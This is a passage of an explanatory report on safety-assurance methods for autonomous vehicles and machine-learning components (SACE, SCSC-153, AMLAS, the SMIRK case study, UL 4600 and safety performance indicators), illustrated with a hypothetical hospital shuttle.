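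Stage 6 addresses hazardous behaviour that comes from the design, the weakest area of the older software standards. Much of the technique is conventional. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers apply guidewords such as "more" and "less" to each part of a design and ask what could go wrong. For a perception system, "less" could mean detecting fewer people than are present. SACE suggests extra guidewords, including "erroneous but credible", for information that is wrong but looks plausible. In its example, a passenger shuttle uses cameras to measure its distance from the footpath. The cameras work poorly in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to pedestrians. This hazard comes from the decision to use these cameras for this task, not from a fault in them.

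### Leaving the operating context

Stage 7 has little precedent in machinery safety, where the owner largely controls the surroundings. Developers first describe the surroundings outside the ODM and their hazards, though Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that developers can include only what they manage to imagine. They then have to show that the system recognises the ODM's boundary, crosses it safely and has a suitable plan for what to do outside it.

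Suppose the shuttle's ODM requires visibility of at least 15 m, and fog thickens as it nears the same crossing. The shuttle has no instrument for measuring visibility. SACE allows a substitute measurement in such cases, so the developers use the distance at which the camera can still pick out lamp posts marked on the shuttle's map. They set the working limit at 20 m to allow for delay and error. They also require two minutes of clear readings before normal driving resumes, so that drifting fog does not switch the shuttle in and out of normal driving.

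SACE lists four situations to check: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside, and re-entering. In each, recognition could come too early or too late, be mistaken, or last too long or not long enough. The lamp posts fail this check because a lit lamp shows through fog at a distance where a person in dark clothes does not. The shuttle could register 25 m of visibility when it already could not detect a wheelchair user 8 m away. This is the second row of the decision table, where a person is on the crossing but the shuttle's software represents the crossing as empty. The developers need a different substitute or a much larger margin.

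SACE models transitions between four states, defined by whether the system is inside or outside the ODM and whether it is operating autonomously. The fog takes the shuttle outside the ODM while it is still operating autonomously, which SACE treats as a higher-risk state that should not last long. According to the accompanying table, ending autonomous operation should be safe if somebody can take control successfully and in time. That condition is the main problem for a driverless shuttle. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's steering after taking over. At 20 km/h, the shuttle travels about 194 m in that time, and a remote operator would have a harder job than a driver in the seat.

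The developers therefore need a minimum risk strategy, a planned response that keeps the danger as low as possible. A submersible that sinks too deep can rise again, but the shuttle cannot remove the fog. Stopping immediately might leave it on the crossing or in front of the ambulance entrance. A reasonable strategy would be to slow to 5 km/h, clear the crossing, stop in the next lay-by and call an operator.

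SACE requires the developers to verify this strategy as well. They must therefore produce evidence about driving in fog, even though they excluded fog from the ODM because they could not show that normal driving was safe in it. This is feasible only because the strategy is much less demanding than normal driving. At 5 km/h the shuttle can stop in about 1.2 m, so a simple short-range sensor might be enough.

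The developers must also record which risks each affected group is prepared to accept, because the patients on the crossing bear the risk of a strategy the engineers choose.

### Verification and the 2026 revision

In stage 8, the developers choose testing, mathematical proof or both, and justify the choice. Tests should cover every safety requirement, the features of the ODM and combinations of them, the operating scenarios, and rare events with serious consequences. If the developers use simulation, they must show that it represents the real surroundings well enough. Proof avoids the problem of test coverage, but it applies to a model of the system, which may differ from the vehicle on the road. Hawkins and colleagues advise using proof cautiously and together with testing. SACE gives no figure for how much testing is enough.

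Version 1.1 mainly changed this stage, revising the names and descriptions of the documents that the developers produce and updating the argument pattern. The other changes were minor, so the method is largely unchanged since 2022. The guidance still lists case studies as planned.

### What SACE leaves out

The top claim covers the shuttle's whole operational life, but SACE covers only work done before it enters service. Someone else has to supply the argument for maintenance, monitoring and incident response. *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations* (McDermid, 2023) discusses how an operator has to change its safety management when it receives an autonomous system, such as a campus shuttle, that comes with its own safety case.

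SACE deals with one system at a time. It covers the shuttle's encounters with other vehicles, including autonomous ones, but not the additional problems that arise when shuttles cooperate, for example by agreeing which goes first at a junction.

It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, because that definition depends on law, ethics and the risk that the people affected will tolerate. This division of work is reasonable, but most of the main claims use "sufficient" or "sufficiently", so two companies could follow all eight stages, gather the same evidence and still disagree about whether to release the shuttle.

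### Objectives without a process

The Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance, SCSC-153, is looser. The fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), lists objectives but does not prescribe a development process or an argument structure. It uses words such as "appropriate" so that it can apply to any industry, and developers are expected to justify how they have interpreted these words.

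The third version, SCSC (2022), has 44 objectives at three levels.

| Level | Subject | Sample objective | What it could mean for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Turning an input into an output | "Data captures the required algorithm behaviour." | The training photographs include wheelchair users |
| Autonomy architecture | Building the computation into a system that tolerates its faults | "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." | The shuttle slows down when its images look unlike the training photographs |
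| Platform | What the whole system should and should not do | "Unavailability or unreliability of interacting items does not make the platform unsafe." | The shuttle remains safe if it loses its link to the control room |

Each objective comes with a discussion and possible ways to meet it. Developers may put less effort into less critical systems, but they may not drop any objectives. DO-178C, by contrast, removes some at its lower levels. Developers should also record plausible techniques they decided not to use and explain why. Some objectives cover topics that SACE omits, such as in-service monitoring and software updates. If an update fails, SCSC suggests returning to the last configuration that worked.

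This flexibility makes compliance hard to judge. McDermid and colleagues, several of whom also wrote SACE, object that the Club's guidelines fall short of objective criteria. The objection is fair, since two assessors could easily disagree about what counts as "appropriate" training data. SACE is only partly better, because an assessor can check whether the developers produced the decision analysis but still has to judge whether it is good enough. In 2022 the Club itself described its objectives as better justified in theory than in practice and not yet "proven through use". Its web page, SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, calls the third version of the guidance a first step towards recognised good practice.

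The Club also compared its objectives with York's Body of Knowledge (a broader collection of guidance), AMLAS, and a 2019 draft of UL 4600. It found no significant omissions, but it matched only the main headings and warned that meeting an objective might not fully satisfy the corresponding item in another document. AMLAS requires developers to build an assurance argument at every stage, while SCSC-153 covers only the evidence for such an argument. The UL 4600 draft was more explicit than SCSC-153 about the need to keep demonstrating safety after release. The Body of Knowledge had no clear counterpart to the Club's four objectives on software and computing hardware. The Club has since moved the comparisons into a separate document, SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (2024), which it does not plan to update. The comparisons correspond to the third version, which came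 out six months before SACE.

### The BIG Argument

York has since tried to combine its methods. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems guidance* presents the BIG Argument as a single approach to the entire safety case, which also covers frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Besides SACE and AMLAS, the centre has an ethics framework, PRAISE, which developers, operators and regulators can use to justify or challenge the claim that a use of AI is ethically acceptable overall. SACE users need a definition of "sufficiently safe" before they can finish stage 3, and an ethical argument can help to justify the one they choose.

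## What evidence is asked for about a machine-learning component?

In York's approach, SACE leads to a safety requirement for the hospital shuttle's pedestrian detector, for instance that it must detect anyone in the shuttle's path from at least 10.5 m. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the evidence that the detector meets this requirement. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which run alongside model development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the final stage and adds a worked example.

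Each AMLAS stage produces artefacts, which can be documents, data sets, test results or the model itself. The 2021 version has 34 artefacts. At the end of each stage, the developers use them to fill in a GSN argument pattern, and the six completed arguments make up the component's safety case. The comparisons in the last column below are approximate.

| Stage | Main artefacts | Claim they support | Nearest conventional counterpart |
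|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component; safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment | Allocating system requirements to software |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the model; validation results | The model's requirements are a valid development of the component's | Refining high-level requirements into low-level ones |
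| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; data generation log; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | No exact match; detailed design comes closest |
| 4. Model learning | The model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient | Coding and the programmers' own tests |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results; verification log | The model satisfies each safety requirement on data it has not met before | Independent testing against requirements, without structural coverage |
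| 6. Deployment | Log of erroneous behaviour; operational scenarios; integration test results | The component still satisfies its requirements inside the system and in operation | Hardware and software integration, then system testing |

The stage 1 argument includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers have given the component the right requirements. The evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole system. Other parts of the system can reduce what is required of the component. If a simple short-range sensor could also stop the shuttle, the network's requirement could be less strict, as it was for the reactor protection system at Sizewell B, which had a backup. Human oversight may also count, but Hawkins and colleagues want developers to allow for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

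### From a stop sign to a metric

Paterson and colleagues work through the example of a car that must obey stop signs. They begin with the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of stop signs in 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one of them. The camera films each sign many times as the car approaches, so the car can tolerate some missed frames. The detection distance depends on the car's top speed and its braking on a bad road. The resulting requirements, with illustrative numbers, are:

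- The detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 m.
- The probability that it reports a stop sign where there is none is below 1% in each frame.
- It places signs within 1.2 m of their true position.

These would apply to any detector, whatever the technology. In stage 2, the developers translate them into quantities they can measure on a model. Detectors of this kind draw a box around each object they find, and testers score each box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two cover. Mean average precision combines the accuracy of the boxes, the share of real signs found and the share of reported signs that are real into one score between 0 and 1. The performance requirement in the example is a score of at least 0.90. The robustness requirement is that the score holds across four levels each of rain,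 fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some could not occur.

The step from three requirements to one score is the weakest part of the example. A mean average precision of 0.90 does not determine how many signs the detector misses at the setting used in the car. The 2021 guidance warns against relying too much on a single measure. Paterson and colleagues require developers to show that a model with an acceptable score also satisfies the three original requirements, but their example only describes how to do this.

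The 95% figure also doesn't distinguish occasional misses of every sign from a complete miss of one. If a detector misses one frame in 20 of every sign, the car has plenty of other chances to see each one. But a detector that finds 19 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth, perhaps because a branch covers part of it, also scores 95%, and the car drives straight through the junction. A requirement on runs of consecutive frames would tell the two detectors apart.

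### Data as part of the design

Stage 3 departs most from conventional practice. The developers treat the data set as a design artefact by writing requirements for it, justifying them, logging their decisions and checking the result. The requirements cover four properties.

- **Relevance** is how closely the data match the conditions of use. The shuttle's developers need photographs taken from the height of its camera, and a hospital needs X-rays from the types of machine it owns.
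- **Completeness** is how much of the operating domain the data cover. In one AMLAS example, a classifier must recognise 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obscuration, which gives 16,856 combinations. Developers can rarely cover them all, so they have to identify the gaps and explain why they are tolerable.
- **Accuracy** is mostly about labels. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study in which a model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled on each label together than when they took a majority vote.
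- **Balance** is how the samples are distributed. A model for detecting acute kidney failure reported excellent results, but 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male.

These properties can conflict. A representative sample of 10,000 people at the hospital would include only 500 wheelchair users. Adding more would help the network learn to detect them, but the data would then match the mix of people at the hospital less closely.

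The developers also divide the data into three sets. They train candidate models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. The third set, the verification data, stays hidden from them. With conventional software, programmers can know the tests without much harm, because a reviewer would notice a line of code written only to pass one of them, but nobody can find such a patch among a network's weights. Hawkins and colleagues point out that developers can always find a model that gets a particular sample right without being any better at similar ones. If the shuttle's developers knew that one test photograph showed a wheelchair user under an umbrella, they could train the network on it, and a pass on that test would no longer be evidence that the network could recognize other wheelchair users in the rain.

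The people who collect verification data also have a different aim, which is to find realistic ways to make the model fail. One example in the guidance is a car using high beam on a foggy, rainy, icy day while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side of the road. Data from normal driving would rarely include this. Paterson and colleagues therefore do not require verification data to be balanced or complete. However, a score on deliberately difficult data doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in ordinary use. The hidden data also become less useful each time a model fails, because the developers learn something from the failure report.

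### Training, verification and deployment

In stage 4, the developers usually train many candidate models and choose between them. The choice involves trade-offs, such as accepting more needless braking in return for fewer missed pedestrians, and the developers record their reasons in the development log. This log serves some of the same purposes as design documents for conventional software, but it is much less useful for correcting faults. A programmer can usually trace a bug to the line that caused it, whereas if the shuttle's network performs badly in bright sunlight, its developers can collect more sunny photographs, retrain it and see whether it has improved.

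Stage 5 requires at least one verification activity for each safety requirement, using tests, mathematical proof or both. Proof is possible for some networks, but the proven property may have little relevance to real driving conditions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that a network's output stays the same if the pixel values change by less than 0.06, which is very little evidence of how the network performs in rain. Paterson and colleagues suggest a tool called DeepCert, which varies a recognisable condition, such as fog density, until the model no longer meets its requirement. The developers can then compare that density with the fog they expect.

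For most networks, the claim that the network satisfies a requirement is largely a generalisation from the images somebody chose to test. Tests of conventional software also cover only a sample of cases, but readable code and structural coverage help reviewers judge the cases that weren't tested.

Stage 6 deals with problems that appear when the model is built into a system. For example, a small on-board computer may need a compressed version of the model with less precise weights, and Paterson and colleagues would repeat the verification on that computer. The developers must also predict the model's mistakes and show that the system tolerates them. For instance, the shuttle can carry on tracking a pedestrian it has already seen if it fails to detect them for a few frames, since pedestrians don't vanish. The 2025 version organises this stage around a log of deployment assumptions, such as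 the type of sensor and the expected inputs, and puts more emphasis on monitoring them throughout the system's life.

### SMIRK: a complete safety case in simulation

The best-known application of AMLAS is a pedestrian emergency-braking system called SMIRK, which exists only in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published SMIRK's code, data and safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), after a two-year project involving Swedish research institutes and companies. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its authors.

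SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car will hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. It does this well for images like those it was trained on and badly for others, so if the error is large, the object is probably unfamiliar and SMIRK does not brake. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for something like a traffic cone. The team considered ghost braking very hard for a driver to counteract, whereas a driver can brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses.

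The team chose ideal conditions: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. From this the team derived measurable limits, including locating pedestrians to within 50 cm and processing at least ten images a second. The team took the 93% detection target from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it suited SMIRK.

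To generate the data, scripts moved eight simulated people through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance. Another 100 scenarios used spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders as objects that should not trigger braking. The team used each simulated person in only one data set. The development data had two men and a woman, and the verification data had a different woman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then tested it on the 208,884 verification images.

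| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian network alone | With the check for unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

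Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements with the check in place. Their specification allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-image sequences, but they judge their results against a limit of 3%. Neither version meets the specification. The network alone produces too many false positives, and adding the check corrects this but causes too many repeated misses.

The results support the use of hidden verification data. On the internal test data, the check added only 20 missed pedestrians within 50 m. On the verification data it added 2,762, of which 2,546 were images of the construction worker. He was the only man in that set, and his work clothes probably made him look different from the people in the training data. The child was also absent from the training data, but with the check in place SMIRK still detected 99.4% of the images of the child within 80 m. A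 single overall percentage would have hidden this difference. The failure to detect the construction worker is also worrying because road workers are among the pedestrians a road-safety system is most likely to encounter on a country road.

The team then tested the whole system in 25 pedestrian scenarios, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked every time and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and SMIRK hardly slowed the car before impact. It had detected the pedestrian at the first opportunity, so a better network would not have helped. SMIRK never braked for the geometric shapes.

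The team could not show that any of this would hold on a real road. The simulator contained only what they put into it, so the network had to distinguish people from cones and cubes but never from bins, bushes or deer. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature. The requirements covered only upright people, which would exclude the shuttle's wheelchair users. Borg and colleagues expect the requirements to carry over to real vehicles, but think the data and deployment stages would change the most. They also report that the companies were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability, so the team removed most traces of who had contributed what. They accept that this weakens the study.

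### From test results to real use

Good results in any kind of test, not only in simulators, may not carry over to operation. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) cites a study of a system for classifying skin lesions. It was more accurate than clinicians on images similar to its training data, but did much worse on other images. AMLAS addresses this through relevance requirements, tests on the real system and monitoring. A hospital can also run a new system in the background while staff continue to use the old one. But much of the case for relevance still depends on judgement. In the stop-sign example, the car will drive in the UK, but the images come from Germany and from a different camera. Paterson and colleagues accept the camera because its performance is comparable, and they remove signs that British roads don't have.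 This seems reasonable, although the remaining images still show German roads.

Paterson and colleagues report a more recent use of AMLAS, for a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. This work went further than SMIRK because the system is in clinical trials and clinical use. Deployment revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly detects cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue, which would count as a success in a test of correct diagnoses alone. The team re-evaluated the hazard analysis from the first stage in response, as they should under AMLAS, but the discovery came only after the system had reached clinicians.

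According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, evidence about the AI function alone does not fully cover how clinicians work with it. In stage 1 of AMLAS, developers are meant to consider the human role, and Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with SACE or a sector standard. But Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from York's own research programme and found that only one, on ambulance calls, had used a method for understanding the wider work system.

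Another objection is that AMLAS lists the evidence needed but doesn't specify how much is enough. It sets no minimum accuracy or number of images and, like SACE, takes the acceptable risk as an input. Leaving the targets open is reasonable, since a missed stop sign and a missed tumour have different consequences. The omission is less convincing for the data, because even a team with a clear target gets no rule for deciding how many images would show that the model meets it. A team that needs a number may adopt one that the guidance gives only as an illustration, as SMIRK did with 93%. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the four data properties from a safety perspective remain open questions.

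### Learning by trial and error

AMLAS mainly covers offline supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples before release. In reinforcement learning, the software instead learns by trying out actions and receiving rewards for good results. SCSC had to reword one of its own objectives to cover reinforcement learning, because the original referred to separate training, test and verification data.

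Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt the method as AMLAS-RL. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. The four data properties apply largely to the simulator the agent learns in. The simulator must reproduce real physics (accuracy), cover the operating environment (completeness) and supply the same kind of inputs as the real sensors (relevance). For balance, the training plan must make the agent explore widely and return to some situations.

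The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones. It has to succeed in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in an unsafe zone. Stage 2 involves almost no translation here, because the agent controls the whole vehicle and the vehicle's requirements are therefore also the agent's. Testers have to assess whole sequences of actions, because a single action is hard to judge as safe or unsafe by itself. The requirements still need careful wording. Read literally, the third requires only a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the obstacle, although it presumably means that the vehicle may hit the obstacle in at most one mission in ten.

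Paterson and colleagues limit the 2025 version of AMLAS to more traditional models, such as image classifiers, so it does not cover large language models. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy addresses frontier AI through the BIG Argument.

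## What does UL 4600 add for vehicles with no human supervisor?

UL 4600 is mainly for judging a safety case, whereas SACE and AMLAS are guides to building one. It lists what the safety case for a vehicle without a human supervisor must cover and who must check it. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American non-profit that issues safety standards, published it on 1 April 2020. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the project grew out of a talk at a UL event in April 2018, a month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The current edition is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). It added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

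Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, told Mobility Engineering that the aim was to standardise the safety case and not the product. The standard therefore sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't require a particular technology or a fixed number of test kilometres. A shuttle that relies on cameras and one that relies on laser scanners could both conform.

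### What the safety case has to cover

UL 4600 calls the thing being assessed the "item", because safety may depend on more than the vehicle. For the hospital shuttle, the item could include the server that supplies its maps, the data link to the control room and the inspections at the depot.

The standard does not cover how well people drive or supervise. UL (2023) gives the example of a vehicle that must never hand control to a passenger but tries to do so with three seconds' warning. The standard covers the attempted handover, but not whether three seconds is long enough. The shuttle's developers would have to show that a remote operator's commands reach the vehicle correctly, but they would need other guidance to show that the operator can drive safely by video.

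Developers can leave difficult conditions out of the ODD, but they must then argue that the exclusion creates no unacceptable risk. In UL's example, a vehicle's ODD excludes snow. Snow could still start falling during a trip, so the developers argue in the safety case that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and present evidence that unforecast snow is rare enough in that area for the occasional stop in a live lane to be acceptable. If the same vehicle moved to a snowier city, they would have to make the argument again, even if the software had not changed.

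UL's examples also include a fire scene where a crowd is in the street, hoses cross the road, the traffic lights are out and injured people are hailing driverless taxis to get to hospital. The taxis don't have to provide normal service there, but the developers have to show that the risk is acceptable.

### How the prompts work

Chapters 5 to 17 of UL 4600 consist of numbered clauses, each with a list of "prompt elements" that a safety case should address. UL grades some as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, and labels others as pitfalls, which warn of mistakes. Some are very specific; Mobility Engineering mentions lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road.

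The first example below comes from the December 2019 voting draft of UL 4600, as described in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021). UL (2019) released that draft free for personal use, and most of its text is identical to the first edition. The other examples come from the published standard, as described by Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. The last column applies each example to the shuttle.

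| Clause or prompt | Content | What it could mean for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4.1 (free draft) | Support the claim of acceptable perception with at least the false negative and false positive rates | Report how often the detector misses people and how often it detects people who aren't there |
| 5.4.3.2 (published, required) | Use safety performance indicators where evidence concerns behaviour that is difficult to reproduce | Keep measuring detection in low sun on a wet road, which testers cannot arrange at will |
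| 6.5.1.3 (published, highly recommended) | Predict risk from early-warning measures, compare the predictions with actual incidents, and recalibrate | Check whether a rise in late braking really precedes collisions |
| 14.6.2.2 (published, required) | Consider changes to the indicators when analysing the safety of a software update | Review the thresholds whenever a retrained detector goes into service |

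The clause on perception requires two error rates but sets no limits for them. The developers have to propose limits and argue that they are low enough for this shuttle at this hospital.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) ties a claim in the safety case to a measured quantity and a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) points out that a camera's 1% miss rate is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the vehicle drives.

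Koopman (2021) divides the claim "System avoids pedestrians" into narrower claims, one of which is that the system detects them. Suppose the shuttle's developers attach an SPI to that claim, with a threshold of 20 missed pedestrians in 10,000, because a short-range sensor can handle that many. They first run the shuttle on the shopping street described earlier, where the detector misses about 12 in 10,000, which is within the threshold. When they move it to the hospital, they count about 11 misses among the first 1,000 pedestrians, while the threshold allows two.

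After 10,000 pedestrians the cause is easy to see, because wheelchair users make up about 100 of the 110 people missed. The developers can learn that the claim was false without anyone being hurt.

On Ratiu and colleagues' reading of the standard, the breach obliges the developers to find the root cause, reassess the risk and respond before it causes a loss. The response can include restricting operation, from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet, correcting the system and revising the safety case. Here the developers might limit the shuttle to 10 km/h at once, then retrain the detector with more photographs of wheelchair users. They should also add a separate SPI for wheelchair users, who were too rare on the shopping street for the original SPI to reveal the problem. Ratiu and colleagues note that although a breach shows that a claim is false, the claim can also be false without one.

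The count must also come from a source other than the detector, because the detector's own records would not include the wheelchair users it missed. Someone would have to review the recorded video or compare the detector's output with the short-range sensor's.

Missed detections are a leading indicator, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. Collisions are a lagging indicator, and UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. One reason is that serious incidents should be rare. *A More Precise Definition* gives the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million km. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 100,000 km a year would average one incident a year if it met this budget exactly, but it would still have a 26% chance of two or more in any one year, assuming they occur independently. Two incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the fleet was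 exceeding its budget. Four would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of four or more is only about 2%, but developers would have it only after four serious incidents. An SPI based on the fleet's incident rate also differs from a runtime monitor, because a single vehicle cannot detect the breach.

Ratiu and colleagues, some of whom work for Volkswagen companies, doubt that any set of SPIs can be known in advance to be sufficient, because the environment is open, the safety case is too large to attach an SPI to every claim, and a warning may come too late. They propose "meta-SPIs" to check the indicators themselves. For example, if the shuttle injured somebody and no lower-level SPI had been breached beforehand, this would reveal a gap in the set. Another meta-SPI would show that breaches were arriving faster than the safety team could analyse them. These additions are sensible, but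 Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated them, and the first reveals a gap only after somebody has been injured.

### Who assesses the safety case

Conformance requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by Koopman, a principal contributor to the standard, was last updated in 2021 and explains the two roles. Experts in the development team judge the technical substance. The independent assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and that each claim can be traced to an argument and each argument to evidence. The assessor could be an employee of the same company, although Koopman encouraged companies to use an outside body such as TÜV or Intertek.

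This arrangement leaves much of the technical judgement to people who want the vehicle to succeed. It also strengthens the common worry that prompt lists can turn into checklists. For example, developers might answer a prompt about wheelchair users by saying that their training data include them and linking to a folder of 12 photographs. The answer is complete and traceable, but 12 photographs are plainly too few.

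Koopman answers complaints about the length of the lists by saying that developers have to deal only with what matters for their vehicle, and that the lists are meant to keep them from missing something. UL also describes the lists as non-exhaustive and its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a team that stops at the last prompt has misread the standard. This answers the objection for a conscientious team, which may well learn of hazards it had not considered. For a careless team, the safeguard is an assessor who checks more than completeness. SPIs also help, since a well-chosen one would expose the 12 photographs once the shuttle was in service, although the careless team would be choosing the SPIs too.

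### The burden of proof compared with ISO 26262

ISO 26262 assigns an ASIL to each hazard and recommends development methods for each level. Its committee has therefore already made many of the decisions about how much work is enough, so a developer can defend a brake controller largely by showing that the team followed the tables of recommended methods. Under UL 4600, the developer has to propose what would be enough and defend that proposal to the assessor. UL told NIST, the US standards agency, that it chose this approach because its usual prescriptive one was not practical for these products.

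ISO 26262 also requires a safety case. According to *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023), the evidence for it comes from development work products, such as analyses and test reports. Koopman and Widen (2024) write in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that ISO 26262 deals with injuries to people caused by malfunctions, while UL 4600 also counts damage to property, animals and the environment. They add that the car industry usually assesses the risk of each hazard separately, whereas UL 4600 highly recommends adding up the risks of the whole item. For example, a hundred hazards that each cause one serious injury per 100 million km together cause one per million km.

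ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, judged by society's moral concepts. Under UL 4600, an item is safe if its remaining risk is acceptable as defined by its own safety case. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives latitude to whoever writes the case. The developer therefore has a greater burden of proof than under ISO 26262, but also more say in what must be proved.

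Developers can use UL 4600 together with ISO 26262. They could design the shuttle's brakes under ISO 26262 and use the results to support one part of the UL 4600 safety case. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) likewise treats UL 4600 as complementary to ISO/TS 5083, the international specification for automated driving.

### What companies have published

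Uber's self-driving division published its own safety case framework in July 2019, before UL 4600 came out, and let anyone reuse it. The framework's top claim was that Uber's vehicles were safe enough to be on public roads. Nat Beuse, the division's head of safety, and representatives of Aurora, Argo AI, Intel and Nissan joined the panel that approved UL 4600. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), in a presentation for Edge Case Research, which developed the standard with UL, list all of these companies as supporters, but that doesn't show that the companies' vehicles conform to the standard.

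Waymo was more reserved about UL 4600. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls it a "suggested standard" and stresses that it prescribes no overall design process or safety methodology. Waymo has since developed its own approach, which *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) summarises. The approach has the same goal as ISO 26262, the absence of unreasonable risk. It also resembles UL 4600 in using claims, arguments and evidence, and in treating confidence in safety as something that should grow over the system's life. Waymo uses its own Case Credibility Assessment to judge whether the argument is reasonable and trustworthy.

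BMW's *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the framework behind the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. UL 4600 would cover only the parts of such a system that do not involve the driver. The paper says its examples give up some realism for clarity, particularly in their numbers, so engineers elsewhere can study BMW's method but cannot use the examples to check whether the car is safe enough.

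Outsiders also can't easily check a company's safety case under UL 4600. They can read the standard free online after registering, along with any frameworks companies choose to publish. But a company doesn't have to disclose its safety case, and the assessment report gives only the degree of conformance, not the contents of the case. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". There is no special certificate, and a company doesn't have to announce that it conforms.

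Outsiders can see how the vehicles behave, partly through the incident reports that some laws require. Koopman and Widen cite 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department in which robotaxis interfered with emergency crews. They also describe robotaxis that stopped to avoid a crash, and a stopped robotaxi can block a fire engine. Emergency scenes are clearly within the scope of UL 4600, but the public cannot tell whether any operator's safety case addressed them, or how many such incidents would have counted as a breach of it.

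## How do the road-vehicle standards divide the risk?

UL 4600 puts every source of risk into one safety case. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the risk of road vehicles among four documents. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 (June 2022) covers harm that occurs when nothing has failed, a subject the industry calls safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) covers the parts of a vehicle that use AI, and ISO/TS 5083 (April 2025) covers a complete automated driving system at levels 3 and 4 of SAE International's scale. At level 2, a driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the system drives but can prompt a person to take over, and at level 4, it cannot rely on a person to take over within its ODD. The hospital shuttle would be level 4.

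### Where ISO 26262 stops

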